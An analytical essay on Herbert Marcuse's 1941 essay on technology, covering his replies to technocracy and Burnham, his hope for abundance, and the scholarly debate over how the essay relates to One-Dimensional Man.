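Supporters of two fashionable theories wanted to replace the capitalists with people who understood production. The first theory came from the American technocracy movement, which 馬渡 traces to Veblen's writings and the influence of the engineer Howard Scott. Technocrats wanted to abolish the "price system" and let technicians run the economy. Marcuse objects that if this deepened the gap between experts and the people whose work they coordinate, it would strengthen the forces that block progress. 馬渡 thinks that Marcuse sympathised with Veblen's kind of technocracy and criticised only the German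 version. Marcuse's objection suggests otherwise, since he names the abolition of the price system, a phrase that recalls the title of Veblen's book.

The second theory came from James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he argues that managers were gaining power inside capitalism just as early capitalists had gained it inside feudal society, while the owners withdrew from production into finance and then idleness. In his Partisan Review article (1941), he describes managers and their political allies as the ruling class of the new society. They still have to make the capitalists powerless, curb the masses so that they accept the new order, and fight among themselves for the leading positions.

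Marcuse agrees that management has become more important, but denies that managers are a class. They live on salaries or capital, like members of the existing classes. Executives who look after profits are capitalists or their deputies. Engineers and plant superintendents do necessary work and would share the interests of other producers if they did not also act as deputies for capital and enjoy privileges in return. Their authority comes from this position rather than from their knowledge. The Trotskyist Glotzer (1941) objected more simply that the managers Burnham described as new rulers had no idea they were meant to be taking power. This argument is weaker, since people can dominate others without a theory about it.

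Marcuse's argument works best for American corporations, whose directors often came from wealthy families. Burnham also had the Soviet Union in mind, where managers had no capitalists left to represent. Marcuse doesn't discuss this case. To answer it, he would have to show that Soviet managers served some other group, such as the party leadership, or admit that a group can become a ruling class by controlling industry, without owning it.

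### Abundance and a new individuality

Marcuse's alternative depends on using technics to reduce the time people spend producing what they need. He more likely took this idea from Marx's *Capital* than from the *Grundrisse*. His phrase "beyond the realm of necessity" is close to a well-known passage in the third volume of *Capital*, where Marx makes a shorter working day the basic condition of freedom. Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla traces the idea to Marx's remarks on automation in the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857–58, but a Moscow press first published these in 1939–41, and few copies reached the West before the 1950s.

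Marcuse treats the individual whose decline he describes in the first half of the essay as a product of scarcity. He associates this individual with pioneers, who needed empty land and had to build a home on it. Under such conditions people developed skill, tact and endurance mainly to compete. Mass production makes much of this effort unnecessary, and so removes both the old individual and the struggle that formed him. Marcuse suggests that a different individuality could replace him, based on the uniqueness of each person's body and its position in space and time. He finds a hint of it in factory work, which already takes account of physical differences between people by assigning tasks to the finger, hand, arm or foot according to dexterity, although only to get more work out of them.

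If people had enough goods and no need to compete, they could have their own thoughts, language and passions. They would even have a new kind of property, which would give new content to the old doctrine that linked property and the self. Things would "belong" to people who had made them part of their lives, and nobody would have to defend these things against a hostile society. A gardener's attachment to a tree she planted is perhaps an everyday example.

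Marcuse does not expect permanent happiness. People would still lose those they love, and might feel the loss more sharply when fear of poverty no longer distracted them from it. Conflicts would remain, but he thinks they need not be violent. He ends with a quotation comparing starved appetites to "steam from an overcharged boiler", which would become harmless once society removed the pressure.

Bodily uniqueness is a weak basis for this argument. People can differ physically, as they do in their fingerprints, and still think alike. Marcuse needs the further claim that different bodies, left alone, produce different feelings and ideas, and he offers no evidence for it. Free time would not be enough either, since he has already described how conformity spreads into relaxation and entertainment. Besides shorter hours, he requires an end to competition, but mass production can't supply everything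 people compete for, such as admiration, love and the house with the best view.

Marcuse distinguishes this vision from collectivism, which he thinks treats society as a large individual with its own interests. People see society this way when they compete with one another and encounter it mainly as police, schools and employers. Collectivists end the competition but keep society as a separate power over everyone. Marcuse also rejects all programmes for undoing industry, because they lead people to distrust the instruments that could free them. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) later described the classical Marxist plan in similar terms: the workers destroy the political apparatus but keep the technological one and bring it under social control.

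Marcuse adds that the enemies of technics "readily join forces with a terroristic technocracy". Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla takes this as a reference to Heidegger and other German critics of technology who embraced National Socialism. Marcuse's claim fits them, but it doesn't fit Gandhi, who distrusted machinery and opposed dictatorship.

### Who could bring it about?

Marcuse says that public bureaucracy can promote democracy "as long as the will of the people can effectively assert itself". But he also argues that the apparatus shapes what people think, feel and want. If it does, a majority may freely vote for whatever suits large-scale industry, and public control would change very little.

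Marcuse names no group that could break out of this circle. The working class, the obvious candidate, would need critical rationality, which he says can develop fully only in groups whose organisation does not copy the apparatus. By his own account, unions and mass parties do copy it. 馬渡 reports that the Japanese scholar 山之内 (Yamanouchi) makes a similar criticism of Marcuse's thought as a whole. 山之内 argues that because Marcuse described the absorption of the workers so pessimistically, he could only place his hopes in a utopian future for technological rationality.

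Marcuse could reply from the essay that the absorption is incomplete. Society still teaches the principles of liberty by which critics judge it, though in a weakened form. Work also gives people a reason to apply those principles. A clerk who sees that he could do his superior's job has learned from working in the apparatus that the superior's authority rests on power. Marcuse also writes that the struggle against fascism has made everyone aware of what freedom means. These points make his hope for the democracies less arbitrary than it first looks, particularly as he only says what public control could achieve and never predicts that it will. *Democracy, Social Change, And One-dimensionality* defends his analysis of social change on similar grounds, arguing that people who know the potential for both change and repression are better placed to form a strategy.

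But a strategy needs people to carry it out. The reply explains how a clerk might come to doubt his superior, but not how thousands of doubters could act together. On Marcuse's account, a small group can keep its critical ideas but has little power, while a large one gains power by adopting the methods of the apparatus. He would need an example of a large organisation run by its members, and he gives none.

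The lesson of fascism might also fade once the enemy had gone. Marcuse (1947), in *33 Theses*, saw the world dividing into a neo-fascist and a Soviet camp, which would crush or absorb what remained of liberal democracy. In 1941 he had expected abundance to help set people free, but by the 1960s it seemed to reconcile them to the existing order. Mattick (1972) quotes a speech in which Marcuse asked why people with a car, a television and a full larder should need a revolution at all. The University of Regina's *Sociology 319* notes that he looked instead to "outcasts and outsiders", including the unemployed and persecuted minorities. They had more reason to reject that order than the organised workers did, but many of them had no place in production and so could not stop it by refusing to work.

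## How has the essay been reprinted and read?

*One-Dimensional Man* made Marcuse famous in the 1960s, and later readers have compared the 1941 essay with it. They disagree about whether the essay is an early version of the book or presents a different, more hopeful theory.

### Reprints and a translation

According to 馬渡, Marcuse's essay appeared in the journal's last issue, which came out in March 1942. In 1978 Andrew Arato and Eike Gebhardt reprinted it in *The Essential Frankfurt School Reader*, an anthology of the Institute's work, in the part on political sociology. Their headnote describes it as a study of the "fetish" of technical efficiency. By commodity fetish, Marx meant that people treat a thing's value as one of its natural properties, although it depends on how they organise their work. Arato and Gebhardt think that for critical theorists after 1941, especially Marcuse, efficiency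 took over this role in authoritarian industrial states.

Marcuse's influence waned after his death in 1979. Kellner (1994), in *A Marcuse Renaissance?*, attributed this partly to a lack of new texts, while publishers were bringing out many translations of Benjamin, Adorno and Habermas. Between 1989 and 1991 Kellner had worked through the Marcuse archive in Frankfurt and found many unpublished manuscripts, including studies of Nazi Germany. He then edited *Technology, War and Fascism* (1998), the first of six volumes of Marcuse's collected papers. The 1941 essay comes directly after Kellner's introduction and is followed by Marcuse's paper on state and individual under National Socialism.

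In 2025 the Madrid press Trotta published a Spanish translation by José Manuel Romero in *La teoría crítica en la era del nacionalsocialismo*. Romero collected six essays that Marcuse wrote for the Institute's journal between 1934 and 1941. This essay comes last, after pieces on liberalism, essence, culture, critical theory and happiness, whereas it comes first in Kellner's volume.

This order can affect how people read the essay. *La crítica de las ideologías en Marcuse* (Blanco Rodríguez, 2025), a review of the Spanish volume, connects it with the preceding essay, on hedonism, in which Marcuse had distinguished true needs from false ones. Blanco Rodríguez reads the 1941 essay as recommending that technics serve true needs instead of those that firms create to feed their markets. In 1941 Marcuse mentions a person's "true interest" but does not sort needs in this way. He does so again in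 *One-Dimensional Man*, so the connection makes the essay seem closer to that book than its own wording does.

### Is technics neutral?

In 1941 Marcuse held that technics "by itself" could serve liberty or oppression. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, he writes that people can no longer maintain the traditional notion of the "neutrality" of technology. That claim alone is consistent with the essay, in which he had called only technics neutral, never technology. But he contradicts the essay when he goes on to say that domination operates "already in the concept and construction of techniques". He does so again in the first chapter, where he calls the techniques of industrialisation "political techniques" and says that a really different society would need a different technical basis.

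Suppose the workers in a car factory took it over. On the 1941 view, they could keep the assembly line, decide for themselves what to make and go home early. On the 1964 view, the line itself is part of the problem, because its designers divided up the work so that managers could control it and no worker had to understand the whole. The workers would eventually have to build a different kind of factory.

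Marcuse argues for the later view in the sixth chapter, starting with physics. Since Galileo, scientists have described nature in measurable quantities and left out any purposes it might have. A river, for example, has a volume and a rate of flow but no purpose. Marcuse thinks this presents nature from the outset as material to control. He calls this outlook a "technological a priori" because it comes before any particular machine. To support the point, he cites the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that geometry grew out of measuring land and that mathematical science still has a practical aim hidden in its concepts.

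Marcuse then argues that, just as scientists stripped nature of everything but its quantities, employers came to treat people as units of labour power, measured in hours. Knowledge that can serve any purpose suits such a society well. He concludes that domination now extends itself "not only through technology but as technology".

The obvious objection is that a method for controlling things doesn't favour any particular controller. Marcuse considers a version of this objection and grants that a computer can serve a capitalist administration as well as a socialist one, and that a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, can be as useful to a peace party as to a war party. But he answers that technics shapes an entire culture once it has become the universal form of material production.

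In this answer, Marcuse moves from single machines to a whole way of producing and living, which is roughly what he had called "technology" in 1941. Some of the disagreement between the two texts therefore comes from a change in what he is judging. But he also claims that the general direction in which society applied science was "inherent in pure science". This claim has no counterpart in the 1941 essay, where he counted the physicists' matter-of-factness among the weapons against oppression.

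### Automation and the end of toil

The two texts are much closer on freedom from toil. In 1941 Marcuse hoped that mechanisation and standardisation would let people spend less time producing necessities and more in "the arena of free human realization". In 1964 he wrote that the same two processes "might release individual energy into a yet uncharted realm of freedom beyond necessity". He imagined production so automated that it met everyone's vital needs and left only a marginal amount of necessary work. He thought central control of such production could make individual autonomy possible. He added that the machine's power is "only the stored-up and projected power of man".

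In practice, he says in the book, the opposite is happening. Society uses its growing productivity to create new needs, and people keep working to satisfy them. In 1941 he wrote that the average man cared more for his car than for any living being, and in 1964 that people "find their soul" in their cars, hi-fi sets and split-level homes. The earlier remark was an aside about misdirected affection, but in the book he uses the idea to help explain why people with the means to work less do not demand it.

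By 1964 Marcuse also gives a darker account of how people come to comply. In the essay, they take in the demands of the apparatus and make them their own. He later doubts this description, because people can only take something in if they have an inner self separate from society. He now prefers the word "mimesis", meaning that people identify with their society directly. That leaves them with less to resist with. In the essay, by contrast, everyone who faced fascism still knew what freedom meant.

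Marcuse's view of oppression had also broadened by the time he wrote *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). The essay's example was a dictatorship that ruled partly by terror, and he hoped that public bureaucracy could restrain private power in the democracies. The book extends the word "totalitarian" to societies that control people by manipulating their needs, which he says is compatible with having several parties and newspapers. He writes that "free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves," meaning that voters can choose their leaders but not a different way of life.

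Even so, the book is not simply pessimistic. Marcuse warns in its introduction that he will waver between two hypotheses: that advanced industrial society can prevent any fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that there are forces that may bring such change about. He considers the first tendency dominant but says no clear answer is possible. He has much more doubt about whether people will come to want a different life than about whether machines could support one.

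### The case for a single theory

Abromeit uses this common ground to argue that Marcuse's theory of technology remained essentially the same until the late 1960s, and he traces it through the books in between. In *Eros and Civilization* (1955), Marcuse argued that people would escape alienated labour by completing mechanisation, so that machines did the work that left no room for human abilities. In *Soviet Marxism* (1958), he described a system in which dissent counted as mistreatment of the machine, but he still thought that technological rationality could become "a powerful vehicle of liberation". Each book, like the essay, describes domination through technology and hopes that the same technology could free people.

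Abromeit stresses this continuity partly to argue against Andrew Feenberg and the historian Richard Wolin, who both find a deep and lasting influence of Heidegger in Marcuse's later work. If Marcuse had worked out his theory by about 1940, from Marx and the Institute's debates about Germany, then the ideas he took from Husserl and Heidegger in 1964 were a supplement. Abromeit says they clarified and deepened the criticism of technological rationality without fundamentally changing it.

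This convincingly answers the claim about Heidegger, but it understates how much Marcuse's view of neutrality changed. Abromeit himself calls the book's use of phenomenology "genuinely new" and explains that Marcuse needed it to show that even the most abstract scientific concepts are not neutral. Someone who comes to believe this can no longer expect to free people just by putting the existing equipment to better use.

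馬渡 also sees continuity in Marcuse's thought from the 1940s to the 1960s, and cites Vincent Geoghegan, who in 1981 traced the pessimism of *One-Dimensional Man* back to the essay. In both texts, 馬渡 says, Marcuse separates technics from technology and criticises the alliance of technical and political power. The texts differ on how people are to escape. In the 1960s Marcuse wanted technics to merge with art, so that imagination and a sense of beauty would guide what people made. 馬渡 finds no such idea in the essay, where Marcuse defended the critical side of the older individualism and did not look for a new kind of reason. He suggests that in 1941 Marcuse hoped to unite technics with labour, as in a craftsman's workshop.

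The essay supports the first half of this better than the second. It discusses art only as something that mass culture is dissolving. Marcuse writes that art, literature and philosophy had been true because they showed possibilities that reality excluded. He thought their decline might even be enriching, now that all mankind was fighting for freedom and happiness. He doesn't propose that engineers learn from artists or from craftsmen. He mainly wants technics to shorten the time people spend at work.

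馬渡 and Abromeit also date the turn to art differently. 馬渡 finds it in *One-Dimensional Man*, with roots in *Eros and Civilization*, whereas Abromeit connects it with the protest movements of the late 1960s. If 馬渡 is right, the theory was already changing in *One-Dimensional Man*, the book Abromeit uses to show that it had stayed the same.

### The case for a more hopeful essay

In their headnote, Arato and Gebhardt call two attitudes in the essay "anomalous" compared with Marcuse's better-known later position. One is the belief that technique as such, including existing techniques, is politically neutral. The other is the belief that people could use techniques, even bureaucratic ones, for progressive ends through democratic reform.

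Their reading on reform is well supported by what Marcuse wrote in 1964 about elections. The essay's view of technology as neutral is harder to call an anomaly, because he later returned to something like it. Abromeit quotes a passage written after *One-Dimensional Man* in which Marcuse calls science and technology great vehicles of liberation, and says that "only their use and restriction in the repressive society" turns them into vehicles of domination. But in the same period he also wrote that science and technology would have to change their direction and goals before they could set anyone free. He seems to have held both views for years without fully reconciling them.

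Blanco Rodríguez stands between the two camps. He thinks anyone who knows *One-Dimensional Man* will read the essay as an early version of it, because Marcuse already describes a rationality that leads people to accept the apparatus and make its requirements their own. But he finds the book clearly negative about technology as a whole, in line with Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, while in 1941 Marcuse still distinguished technology from technics, which he considered neutral. The two works do differ in this way, though "clearly negative" fits the book's chapter on science much better than its passages on automation.

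Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla reports Kellner's view that the essay differs from the work of other Frankfurt School members, who tended to treat technology mainly as an instrument of domination. On Kellner's reading, Marcuse avoided both the technocrat's faith that technology brings progress by itself and the technophobe's belief that it can only oppress. Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla agrees, and thinks this balance would help a public debate that is still stuck between enthusiasm and alarm. He reads the essay's ending as a political goal that people have yet to reach, not as a forecast. He also thinks Marcuse kept his hope in later years, and still believed when he wrote *One-Dimensional Man* that progressive movements could change technology.

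Marcuse's position is more balanced than his presentation of it. He spends most of the essay on compliance, crowds and bureaucracy, and discusses the benefits of technics mainly in the last few pages. The first half alone reads much like the gloomier parts of *One-Dimensional Man*.

Marcuse had doubts about the workers before he changed his mind about technics. Kellner finds several of the book's main positions in the theses Marcuse wrote in 1947, including the claims that capitalism had absorbed the working class and that no force for radical change existed. In the 1941 essay Marcuse had already described much of the labour movement as part of the apparatus. He still planned a joint study of theories of social change with Franz Neumann, which Kellner contrasts with the more pessimistic philosophy that Horkheimer and Adorno were developing. A reader can accept either Marcuse's doubts about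 the workers or his later rejection of the neutrality of technics without accepting the other.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas rejected Marcuse's later idea of a different technology. In a 1968 essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday, which Abromeit discusses, Habermas argued that technology follows the structure of work itself. As long as people have to work to support themselves, they will need tools that reliably produce the results they want, and he could not see how a "qualitatively different" technology would do this. Abromeit answers that work and technology have taken very different forms in history and could do so again.

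Habermas's objection does little to weaken the 1941 essay, because Marcuse asks there for different control over production and less work, never for a new kind of science. The earlier theory is easier to defend in this respect, but it gives the workers in the car factory no reason to redesign the assembly line, even if its inventors had built it to control people like them.
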